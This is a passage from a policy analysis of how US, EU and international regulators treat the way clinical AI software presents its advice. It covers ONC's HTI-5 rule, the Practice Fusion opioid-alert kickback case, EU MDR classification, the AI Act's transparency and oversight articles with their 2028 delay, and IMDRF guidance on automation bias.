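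Ten participants are also too few to detect uncommon mistakes. If 5% of physicians misread a display, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten will.

### What HTI-5 changes

ONC proposed HTI-5 in December 2025, less than a year after vendors had to start meeting the new criterion. The proposal went much further than the final rule, as the table shows.

| Requirement | Under HTI-1 | HTI-5 proposal | HTI-5 final rule |
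|---|---|---|---|
| Source attributes for predictive tools | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Risk management for predictive tools | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Safety-enhanced design | User-centered design and summative testing | Remove | Kept, but reportedly with attestation instead of summative testing |
| All 60 certification criteria | In force | Remove 34, revise 7 | 14 removed, 7 revised |

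The requirements for usability testing are the least certain. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* marked the safety-enhanced design criterion for complete removal. Pennic reports that ONC kept its baseline usability requirements in the final rule. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter, adds that vendors will attest to their design process instead of submitting summative test results. If that is correct, the criterion remains but no longer produces data on users.

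ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, and published it two days later. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives December 28 as the effective date, with some provisions following on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, HTI-1's disclosure requirements therefore remain in force for about three more weeks.

### ONC's reasons and the reply

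According to Reed Smith, ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical essay on the final rule, reports that ONC justified removing the cards by saying that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

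HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, assuming that annual savings of $108.1 million continue forever. That figure covers every change in the rule, so it doesn't show how much the cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, welcomed several of ONC's changes without mentioning the cards.

A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the cards were really for the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety. A committee could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. Without the rule, a hospital has to negotiate for the same information in its contract.

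ONC accepted a very similar argument elsewhere in HTI-5. Gayed reports that the agency dropped its plan to remove 13 privacy and security criteria after providers objected that they would have to verify those features themselves. The objection was strongest among small and rural providers, which have little leverage in contract negotiations with vendors. These providers will presumably also struggle to make a large vendor disclose its validation results. ONC could answer that a missing security feature exposes patient data directly, whereas a missing card matters only if someone would have used it.

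Its argument that other rules already cover safety is weaker. FDA does not review non-device decision support. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and other health care organizations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use variables such as race or sex. The model card was a convenient place to look. The rule also does not address a recommendation that misleads physicians equally often for every group of patients.

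### Do source attributes change decisions?

There is little evidence either way. ONC's argument, as Nonalgorithmic and Pennic report it, is about how often clinicians opened the cards, not whether the cards improved decisions when someone read them. The critics' argument about hospital committees is plausible, but a count of the tools that committees rejected or restricted because of what they read would strengthen it.

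A card can be useful even if physicians rarely open it, so counting clicks at the bedside can miss its effect. Suppose a committee reads the stroke model's card once, sees that the developer never validated the model in patients over 70, and switches it off for them. That single reading would affect the care of every older patient, even if physicians afterward opened the card for only one patient in 1,000.

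There is better reason to doubt that cards help physicians during a visit. A card, like the AI Facts labels that Gerke proposes, contains only general facts about the model, and a busy physician would have to apply them to the individual patient.

ONC could have responded to low use by requiring a shorter card or by moving the one or two most relevant limits into the output. Removing the requirement makes sense if the information has no value to anyone, but if it is useful and hard to reach, the problem is partly how it is presented.

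### The Practice Fusion case

Practice Fusion sold a web-based health record used mainly by small medical practices. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid company, later identified as Purdue Pharma, in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. Purdue paid nearly $1 million for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids.

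According to the Justice Department, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind alerts and the criteria that triggered them, and in some cases draft the wording. The civil settlement of about $118.6 million also covered arrangements for 13 other alerts.

The opioid alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. Bloomberg's 2020 account describes a prompt about the patient's pain, followed by a menu of treatments that ranged from a referral to a pain specialist to an opioid. A rule that favored lists of options over instructions would have done little to stop the alert, because it already used a list and the sponsor's influence was on the menu's timing and contents.

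Court documents state that clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The alert may not account for the whole difference, since clinicians who saw a pain alert may also have treated more patients in pain. Whatever the size of the effect, the case shows that a vendor was willing to sell the design of an alert and that a drug company expected to profit from it.

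Prosecutors relied on the Anti-Kickback Statute, which makes it a crime to take payment for recommending products that federal health programs pay for. If Practice Fusion had designed the same alert without a sponsor, perhaps because it misread the evidence on opioids, patients would have faced the same risk, but the statute would not have applied.

Disclosure did not prevent the scheme either. ONC's certification criteria at the time required software to let users see who had funded an evidence-based intervention. The Justice Department also alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained its certification by concealing that its software failed separate requirements for exporting patient data. A funding disclosure helps only if the vendor is honest and someone reads it. HTI-5 nevertheless removes a useful check on predictive tools, because an investigator or a suspicious hospital could compare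 the stated funding source with the vendor's contracts.

### Hospitals change the display

Practice Fusion controlled the alert that its customers saw. Large hospitals have much more control over their software than those customers had, and they often decide which alerts to turn on, what threshold triggers them, how to word them and whether they interrupt. The federal criterion, (b)(11), encourages this by requiring certified software to let a limited set of users select interventions and configure them according to a clinician's role.

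Hospitals may have to choose a model's alert threshold themselves. Epic, for example, recommended a range of thresholds for its sepsis model, from 5 to 8. In a 2021 validation study at Michigan Medicine, Wong and colleagues used a threshold of 6. At that setting, the model would have generated alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. A hospital that chose 8 would have had fewer alerts but more missed cases.

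If hospitals can choose among three cut-offs and four displays for the stroke model, and decide whether it interrupts, they can create 24 versions, of which the vendor may have tested only one. A premarket rule could require the vendor to lock the display or to test the settings most likely to change decisions, but locking the display would prevent a hospital from fixing an alert that its physicians have learned to ignore.

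Any rule about the display clinicians actually use would therefore have to apply partly to hospitals. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts, monitor each tool's performance and record how often staff override it. HTI-1 had already required part of such a record: certified software must be able to export the action a clinician took in response to an evidence-based intervention, with the user, date and location. This requirement does not cover predictive tools, but it appears to survive HTI-5, whose cuts concern source attributes and risk management.

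One example of such records comes from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These were payment decisions, and the figures don't show whether the reviewers were right. A hospital that kept the same record for its stroke alert could see how often physicians followed the alert before and after a change in wording. It would still need to check patients' charts to learn which of those decisions were correct.

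## How do European Union rules treat presentation?

European Union law covers more clinical software than US law does, and two of its statutes address how software presents its output. The Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce the risk of use error, and the AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. But neither law clearly requires anyone to measure how a display changes clinicians' decisions. The AI Act's main duties for medical software don't begin until August 2028, and the EU may remove most of them before then.

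The older law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It applies to software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, predicting or treating disease. It has no equivalent of the Cures Act exclusion, so the ranked list of stroke treatments (display B) is a device in Europe no matter how well it explains each entry.

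### Prescribing software and the Snitem ruling

The leading case began with a French rule requiring software for prescribing drugs to be certified under a procedure set by a national health authority. Philips France sold a program for intensive care and anesthesia that already carried the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The company and Snitem, a trade association, argued that France could not demand a second approval.

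In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that such software can be a medical device. According to Soulier Avocats' *What type of software is to be considered as a medical device*, the ruling means that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The software doesn't have to act on the body. Minssen, Mimler and Mak's *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device* describes the ruling as the Court's first on when stand-alone software qualifies.

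A drug-interaction warning can therefore be a medical device in France but unregulated in the United States, where FDA lists such warnings among the outputs it accepts as non-device CDS. The Court applied an older directive, but the MDR's definition is broader because it adds prediction and prognosis, which clearly covers a model that reports a 5% chance of stroke.

The ruling also limits what individual countries can do about presentation. The French certification law required the software to display several things, including drug prices and whether a product was a generic. Agence Europe's *Court says medical prescription support software are medical devices* reports that national certification duties cannot block software that has the CE mark. The Court looked at each function separately, so France might still regulate a price list that has no medical purpose. But a country that wanted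 every stroke tool to show both the 5% and the 95% could not easily make that a condition of sale, and would have to persuade the EU to adopt the rule for all member states.

### Does an instruction put software in a higher class?

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers can generally certify class I software themselves. For the other classes, they need a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to assess devices.

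Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Under this wording, the class doesn't depend on how directive the output is. A bad decision about anticoagulants can lead to a fatal stroke or a fatal hemorrhage, so a literal reading puts all four stroke displays in class III.

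The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member state representatives, takes a different approach in its official guidance, *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The guidance includes a table, borrowed from an international framework, that combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with the role of the software's information. The information may be used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or only to inform it. The table below applies that approach to the stroke model.

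| Display | Most plausible role | Class if the situation is serious | Class if the situation is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** "Start an anticoagulant" | Treats, or at least drives | IIb, or IIa if it only drives | III, or IIb if it only drives |
| **B.** Ranked list with reasons | Informs of options | IIa | IIa |
| **C.** "Elevated stroke risk" | Drives, by predicting a risk | IIa | IIb |
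| **D.** 5% or 95% | Drives, by predicting a risk | IIa | IIb |

A ranked list of options gets the most lenient treatment. A well-known example in the 2019 version puts software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation in class IIa, although choosing the wrong chemotherapy can be fatal. In the critical column, a percentage that leaves the choice of treatment open falls in a higher risk class than a list with a drug at the top. FDA's 2022 guidance had the same oddity, but it matters less in Europe because even software that only informs needs a notified body's review.

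MDCG revised the guidance in June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications but no substantive changes. The guidance isn't binding, and only the Court can settle whether the distinction between informing and driving is a correct reading of Rule 11. Arguably it isn't, since the rule refers to the harm a decision could cause, not to how strongly the software recommends that decision.

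A higher class mostly means closer examination. The notified body checks the technical documentation of every class III product, but only a sample of class IIa products. A maker that replaces display B with display A might therefore face a stricter review, but Rule 11 does not require the reviewer to compare the two displays.

The maker also has a lot of control over the product's class. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explainer for software companies, says that classification depends almost entirely on the intended purpose the maker claims. A company could describe its product as "informing clinicians of treatment options" and still show the first option in letters three times the size of the others. A careful notified body would object if the screen contradicted the description, but it would have less reason to object to type size alone.

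### Misleading statements

Article 7 of the MDR is the closest European counterpart to US misbranding law. The text, reproduced in *Article 7 Claims*, prohibits words, names, trademarks, pictures and other signs that "may mislead the user or the patient" about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. A maker can break the rule by claiming functions the device lacks, creating a false impression about treatment or diagnosis, failing to mention a likely risk, or suggesting uses that the conformity assessment did not cover.

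Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* stresses that the article covers not just the manual but also advertising and any instance of making the device available or putting it into service. The words "may mislead" also help regulators, since they suggest that nobody has to prove a particular physician was deceived.

But Article 7 covers claims about the device, and "Start an anticoagulant" is a claim about a patient. A "clinically proven" badge beside it would fall under the article, as would a display of 99% certainty from a model that is right 80% of the time, if the statement counts as part of making the product available. Like US misbranding law, Article 7 is unlikely to cover either version of display D or a pre-filled order form.

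The article is most useful in cases like Gerke's hypothetical one about melanoma software. If the maker knew that its software missed far more cancers in dark skin and told nobody, it failed to inform users of a likely risk. The maker might fix that failure by putting the error rate in the instructions, without changing the screen.

### Use error, displays and instructions

Annex I of the MDR sets general safety requirements for all devices. Section 5 requires makers to reduce risks from use error by considering the device's ergonomics, the setting, and the knowledge, training and experience of its users. Other provisions require measuring and display scales to follow ergonomic principles, and software on mobile devices to account for the screen's size and contrast.

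Section 4 is probably the most useful part of the annex for regulating presentation, because it ranks the ways of controlling risk. The maker has to try safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. Suppose the maker of the stroke model knows that physicians sometimes prescribe without checking for past bleeding. It could add a prompt about bleeding that appears before "start an anticoagulant", or it could add a one-sentence warning to the manual. Under section 4, it can't choose the manual just because that is cheaper.

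It is hard to decide what counts as an error, and the MDR does not define "use error." A physician who misreads 5% as 50% has clearly made one, but a physician who follows a recommendation to start an anticoagulant has used the software as intended, even if the patient had an unrecorded brain hemorrhage. The general duty to manage risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse should still cover the second case, because the harm comes from using the product. Makers usually follow the usability standard IEC 62366-1 to show that they have dealt with use error.

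Annex I protects patients more explicitly than clinicians against misreading results. For devices that lay people use, section 22 requires the maker to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of error in "the interpretation of the results." If the 74-year-old woman sees her stroke risk in an app, the maker has to consider whether she will understand it. For devices that professionals use, the maker has only the broader duty to reduce the risk of use error.

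The instructions for use must state the device's intended purpose, performance, residual risks and contraindications in terms its intended users readily understand. Section 23 also requires the instructions to be in a suitable format and location. EU law requires drug companies to consult patients about whether medicine leaflets are clear, but the MDR does not require manufacturers to test a device's instructions on the people who will read them.

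A maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation, and the evidence it needs depends partly on what it claims. The MDR defines clinical benefit to include a positive effect on patient management, so a company that claims its stroke software leads physicians to treat the right patients should have evidence for that. But MDCG's 2020 guidance on evaluating software focuses on whether the product yields clinically relevant output. A company that claims only to estimate stroke risk can rely mainly on a study of its estimates, which would give the same result whether the software displayed a 5% chance of having a stroke or a 95% chance of avoiding one.

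Some software on the market has not been through this process. Transition rules that the EU extended in 2023 allow some older products to stay on sale under the previous directive until the end of 2028, provided their design and purpose don't change significantly.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI in many industries and sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, as nearly all software for clinical decisions does under Rule 11. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

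Article 13 requires the provider (the Act's term for the maker) to make a high-risk system transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately." The system's instructions for use must describe its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

Article 13 gives a regulator some basis for objecting to display C, because "Elevated stroke risk" means little to a physician who doesn't know whether the cut-off is 2% or 10%. But a deployer is whoever uses the system under their authority, usually the hospital, so a provider could argue that it complies by stating the cut-off in the instructions it gives the hospital, which the physician who sees the flag might never read. Article 13 also doesn't determine whether the system should show 5% or 95%, since a hospital can interpret either one.

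The words "use it appropriately" could support a stricter reading. If a trial found that 30% of physicians treated the flag as an order to prescribe, a notified body could reasonably doubt that the system enabled appropriate use, but Article 13 doesn't require the provider to run such a trial.

Article 14 is more directly about behavior. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with the help of suitable interface tools. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

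- understand its capacities and limits and notice when something goes wrong;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it recommends; and
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The Act mentions automation bias in the second of these, particularly for systems that provide recommendations. A pre-filled anticoagulant order would satisfy the fourth if the physician could delete it with a click, but the ability to delete it is little evidence that physicians do so when it is wrong.

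### Does Article 14 require anyone to measure automation bias?

On its face, the rule requires the provider to enable people to remain aware of a tendency to over-rely on the tool, but not to ensure that they resist it. A training session or a notice in the software could arguably meet that requirement. Suppose two stroke tools carry an identical notice about over-reliance, but physicians follow 30 of every 100 wrong recommendations from the first tool and 65 of every 100 from the second. Both groups have been equally well informed about the problem, yet physicians using the second tool follow bad advice more than twice as often.

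Article 9, on risk management, provides a better argument for measurement. It requires testing before sale to ensure that the system meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 14's requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively". The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. If physicians accept nine out of ten wrong recommendations, their oversight is not effective in any ordinary sense, and a provider would struggle to show that oversight is effective without observing people doing it.

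A provider could still answer that the metrics concern the model's accuracy and that an expert review of the interface is enough for Article 14. Or it might measure the wrong thing, for example by using a quiz that could show that 95% of physicians know what automation bias is, but not how many would act on a bad recommendation. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" makes it easier for the provider to argue for the cheaper test.

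The Act is best read as requiring a provider to have some evidence that human oversight works, but not to quantify automation bias or compare displays. In practice, technical standards will probably determine what evidence providers gather, because a provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Most providers will do what the standard requires, whether that is a test that includes wrong recommendations or only a paragraph in the manual.

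Hospitals must also follow the system's instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not clearly require hospitals to count how often physicians accept wrong advice. To do so, a hospital would need a record of whether the physician followed each recommendation. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events, but it does not specifically require the log to include that information.

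A hospital that changes the display may take on the manufacturer's duties. Under the MDR, anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that could affect its compliance, takes on those duties. The AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. A hospital that rewrote "Elevated stroke risk" as "Start an anticoagulant" would run some risk of becoming the legal manufacturer. A hospital that kept the original display but told staff to prescribe an anticoagulant whenever the flag appeared probably would not, even though its physicians might treat patients the same way.

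### Manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI. One ban covers subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that distort people's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision." It applies only if a person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Providers and users have had to comply since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

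The ban can cover misleading a physician in a way that injures a patient, because the harm may fall on "another person". It can also cover a technique that distorts behavior even if that was not its objective.

The threshold for purposeful manipulation is still very high for ordinary clinical software. A company that shows a 95% chance of no stroke is stating a fact, and one that openly recommends an anticoagulant is giving advice. Neither is purposefully manipulative just because physicians respond to it. A pre-filled order would be a borderline case only if the company had hidden something, such as an agreement to favor one manufacturer's drug.

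An AI version of the Practice Fusion alert would be a much stronger case, because a drug company's payment was hidden from the physicians who saw the alert. An EU regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive and that it appreciably impaired the physicians' judgment. The company could reply that the physicians saw several treatments and remained free to choose, but the payment would make that defense less convincing. Without a sponsor, the same alert would probably fall outside Article 5, as it would the US kickback law.

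### How the two laws fit together

MDCG (2025) and the board that coordinates the AI Act explain how the AI Act and the MDR apply together to the same product in a set of questions and answers known as MDCG 2025-6. The European Commission (2025) announced the document on June 19. A maker may keep one set of technical documents and one quality system, with the AI Act's requirements added to those of the MDR.

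OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* summarizes what the combined file should contain. Information for users should cover the system's limits, its intended and precluded uses, and the measures for human oversight. Under usability and training, the summary lists the authority to override the system and "protection against automation bias". The latter phrase is stronger than the one in Article 14, because protecting people from a bias means reducing it. A notified body could use the phrase to ask for evidence, but because guidance cannot add a duty to the Act, the body would have little basis for refusing a product whose maker had met the Act's own wording.

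Clinical evaluation remains central under the combined approach. The simplest way for a maker to satisfy both laws would be to have clinicians use the finished product in the clinical study, give them some wrong recommendations, and report how often they accepted these. The same study could then provide evidence of both clinical performance and effective oversight, although neither law requires the maker to do this.

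### The delay to August 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), disagreement over the AI Act's list of product laws had delayed the deal in April. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026.

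| AI Act provision | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, manipulative techniques | February 2, 2025 | In force |
| Article 4, AI literacy | February 2, 2025 | In force, but weaker |
| Articles 13 and 14, for listed uses such as sorting emergency calls | August 2, 2026 | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

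Medical device makers therefore do not have to comply with Article 13 or 14 today. The articles could apply to a tool like the one in Adam and colleagues' crisis-line experiment eight months before they apply to the stroke model, because the Act separately lists systems that evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching help.

Hospitals and makers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union has since weakened this duty, so they now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The change matters for automation bias because training is one way to make clinicians aware of this bias.

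A maker that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before August 2, 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. However, the original Act set a compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, which may include software for some public hospitals.

Under this rule, it matters whether a new display counts as a significant change of design. Replacing a percentage with an instruction changes no calculation, so a maker would naturally call it a minor update. Yet in the crisis-line experiment, the difference between a flag and an instruction determined whether clinicians followed a biased model. If authorities look only at changes to the algorithm, a company could launch display D in July 2028 and switch to display A the following year without ever having to comply with Article 14.

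The omnibus also gives the Commission until August 2, 2027 to identify AI Act duties that it can limit for particular products because other EU law gives equal or better protection. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 are among those it may limit. The Commission could plausibly find that the MDR's rules on instructions for use duplicate parts of Article 13. It would be harder to find an equivalent for Article 14's provision on automation bias, which the MDR never mentions.

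In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

### Will medical devices leave the high-risk regime?

As of December 5, 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements are still set to apply to medical devices from 2028. A separate bill may change that. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 16, 2025) would simplify the device rules and amend Annex I of the AI Act, the list of product laws that determines how the Act applies to each industry.

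The list has two parts. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which now includes medical devices. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into the laws that govern those products. The proposal would move medical devices to Section B. Articles 13 and 14 would then no longer bind makers of clinical software unless the EU added equivalents to the MDR. Read literally, the short list of provisions that still apply to Section B also omits the ban on manipulative techniques.

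The omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B. To avoid a gap, the European Union also required the Commission to add the AI Act's main requirements to the machinery rules, with effect by August 2, 2028. Patients could lose protection from a similar move for medical devices unless the final law includes an equally firm duty and deadline.

The proposal is not yet law. *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reported on November 25 that the European Parliament would vote on it in December. The Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* (Pharmazeutische Zeitung). The committee kept most of the Commission's text but made some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* (RAPS). The Parliament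 and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final version.

A change to Rule 11 could have a similar effect without amending Annex I. An AI device counts as high-risk only if a notified body must assess it. If the revision put more decision support software in class I, that software would generally leave the AI Act's high-risk category, and its makers would certify it themselves.

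### The argument over double regulation

Device makers object to complying with two laws that both require risk management, technical documentation, a quality system, monitoring after sale and, for most clinical software, an outside assessment. They fear paying for the same work twice and waiting longer for approval, which could delay useful products for patients. Elektroniknet's *Wo es regulatorisch gerade (und immer noch) hakt* reports the positions of three German industry associations, BVMed, ZVEI and Spectaris, on the omnibus. Speakers at a conference covered in RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* also wanted a more streamlined framework for AI in health care, but warned against over-reliance on the technology.

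The complaint has some official support, since the European Union conceded in the omnibus that compliance had been more burdensome than expected. But it maintained that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because the Act addresses dangers specific to AI. It also said that companies are already allowed to include the Act's risk and quality requirements in their existing systems.

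The warning about patient safety comes from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it objected in September to a "sector exit" for medical devices. After the committee's decision, it said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell independent checks, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Patients don't choose the software and rarely know that their physician is using it, so they depend on someone else to check what happens when it is wrong.

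The industry's case is weaker on presentation than on paperwork. A company shouldn't have to describe its validation data in two formats for two authorities. But removing Article 14 of the AI Act would also remove its provision on automation bias, which has no counterpart in the MDR. The MDR's duty on use error may not cover a physician who correctly follows a wrong instruction.

The EU could meet both concerns by moving medical devices to Section B and adding a requirement on over-reliance to Annex I of the MDR. Makers would then deal with one law and one assessment. The new requirement could also be clearer than Article 14 if it were based on how often clinicians accept the software's wrong recommendations rather than on whether they are aware that they might do so.

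## How do other jurisdictions and international bodies compare?

Other countries' regulators also tend to treat software more strictly when it directs clinicians more strongly. Much of this approach comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of device regulators. In recent documents, the forum has gone further than US or EU law in asking makers to study how clinicians and software perform together. These documents aren't binding, though, and the device rules in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia don't clearly require makers to test how a display changes clinicians' decisions.

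### The 2014 risk framework

European regulators borrowed their table for classifying medical software from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The original has four categories, from I (lowest potential impact on patients) to IV (highest).

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives management | Software informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
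| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its information immediately or soon. It counts as driving management if it aids a diagnosis or treatment, predicts a risk or guides the next step. It counts as only informing if it provides information, such as a list of options, that no one will act on immediately or soon. In a critical situation, the stroke model could therefore be in category IV if it displays "start an anticoagulant" and in category II if it displays the ranked list, even though the estimate is the same.

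A risk score's category can depend as much on the disease as on how the score is displayed. IMDRF puts risk scores in category I for migraine, II for stroke or heart disease, and III for colorectal cancer in high-risk people, although all three could appear as a bare percentage. Its reasoning about the stroke score is muddled. It cites the criterion for informing management in a critical situation, but it describes software that detects early signs of a disease that is not usually urgent, and elsewhere it counts detecting early signs as driving management. Both readings lead to category II, but if the regulators who wrote the definitions had trouble applying them to a risk score, makers probably will too.

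The category depends only on the software's role and the patient's situation, so explaining the basis of a recommendation does not lower it. In the United States, by contrast, such an explanation can take a ranked list outside device law.

The IMDRF framework is stricter about software for patients. It treats a serious situation as critical if lay people use the product without professional support. Assuming the 5% figure drives management in a serious situation, the software would move from category II to category III if it showed the figure to the 74-year-old woman on her own phone.

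The forum also recognized in 2014 that a new display can meaningfully change a product. One of its examples is a software change that affects how users read or interpret data, so that a patient might be treated differently than with the previous version. Replacing display D with display A fits that description well. IMDRF expects makers to verify and validate changes before release, but it says that only some of its examples are significant and does not identify which.

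A maker might also want its software to give stronger advice as evidence accumulates. According to MobiHealthNews' *FDA floats new draft guidance, created by international group*, the forum's draft on clinical evaluation allowed software that starts by informing clinicians to collect data to support a later claim that it drives management or diagnoses. The stroke tool could launch with the ranked list and switch to an instruction once its results were good enough. But data collected with the list would mainly show how well the model performs, not how many physicians would follow a wrong instruction, because no physician would have seen one.

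IMDRF states that its categories are not a regulatory classification and that countries would need to adapt them further to fit their own rules. A product's category also depends on what its maker says it is for, so the framework has the same weakness as the European rules based on it.

### Studying the clinician and the software together

In January 2025 the forum published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, which supplements the 2014 framework with a longer list of features that makers should describe. One feature is the type of output, but it does not distinguish display D from display A, because a probability and a recommended treatment both count as "clinical interpretation or intervention". The degree of autonomy does not distinguish them either, since the physician makes the decision with all four displays.

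Other questions in the document are more useful for judging presentation. IMDRF suggests asking whether users have enough time to review the basis of the output, whether frequent notifications could desensitize them, and whether the output is the only information needed to drive the next action. These questions are meant to prompt a manufacturer's own analysis, and RAPS (2025) reports that IMDRF did not want anyone to use its considerations as a checklist.

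One of the worked examples is software that searches health records for people with prediabetes. Clinicians review the patients above a threshold but are not told about those below it. IMDRF accepts that some patients the software leaves out could come to harm later. The man whose 1.9% stroke risk is just under the cut-off for a flag is in the same position. Showing his physician the percentage instead of a flag would at least reveal how close he is to the cut-off.

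The document also contains a method that gives makers a reason to test how they present advice. Because nobody agrees on how to calculate the probability that software will fail, IMDRF suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the rest of the risk from other factors. For the stroke tool, this means assuming that the advice is wrong and estimating how often the physician follows it and how often the patient is hurt as a result. Suppose physicians follow 60% of wrong instructions and 25% of wrong flags, and one in ten of the patients they then treat has a serious bleed. The risk is 6% with the instruction and 2.5% with the flag. The model's accuracy doesn't affect either figure, so the difference comes entirely from the display. IMDRF doesn't draw this conclusion, but a maker using the method would need to know how often physicians follow wrong advice, which a presentation test could measure.

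On the same day, the IMDRF published ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Principle 7 recommends assessing the "human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation", in the setting where people will use the device. The assessment should consider users' skills, their understanding of the output and its limits, possible over-reliance, and errors in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. Under Principle 9, makers should give users clear information, including the basis of the output "to the extent possible".

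Principle 7 is the closest thing to an international agreement that makers should test how software affects clinicians. But a maker could follow it by studying a single display, without including wrong advice in the test.

IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) discusses presentation most directly. It points out that one model can produce several types of output, which makers need to evaluate differently because people may use and understand them differently. Its example is a thermometer that could show a temperature in degrees, a category such as "normal" or "fever", or a positive or negative result. The stroke model's percentage and flag differ in the same way. For software that influences clinical decisions, IMDRF says it is important to consider study designs that explicitly assess the performance and safety of the human-AI team.

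Some of the draft's more specific suggestions would not accomplish that. The appendix of common metrics includes accuracy, precision, recall and mean squared error, which all evaluate the model's output, not how often clinicians accept wrong advice. The draft also mentions silent testing as one way to validate usability. In a silent test, the software runs alongside normal care with its output hidden from clinicians. This safely checks the model and its connections to hospital systems, but it can't show how clinicians respond to the display.

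IMDRF warns that over-reliance may develop over time, so testing and early use may not reveal it. It suggests logging users' interactions and investigating when clinicians often override the output even though the model seems to be working normally. A hospital should also investigate when clinicians almost never override it. If the stroke model is wrong for 10% of patients and physicians reject its advice for only 1%, they accept at least nine in ten of its wrong recommendations.

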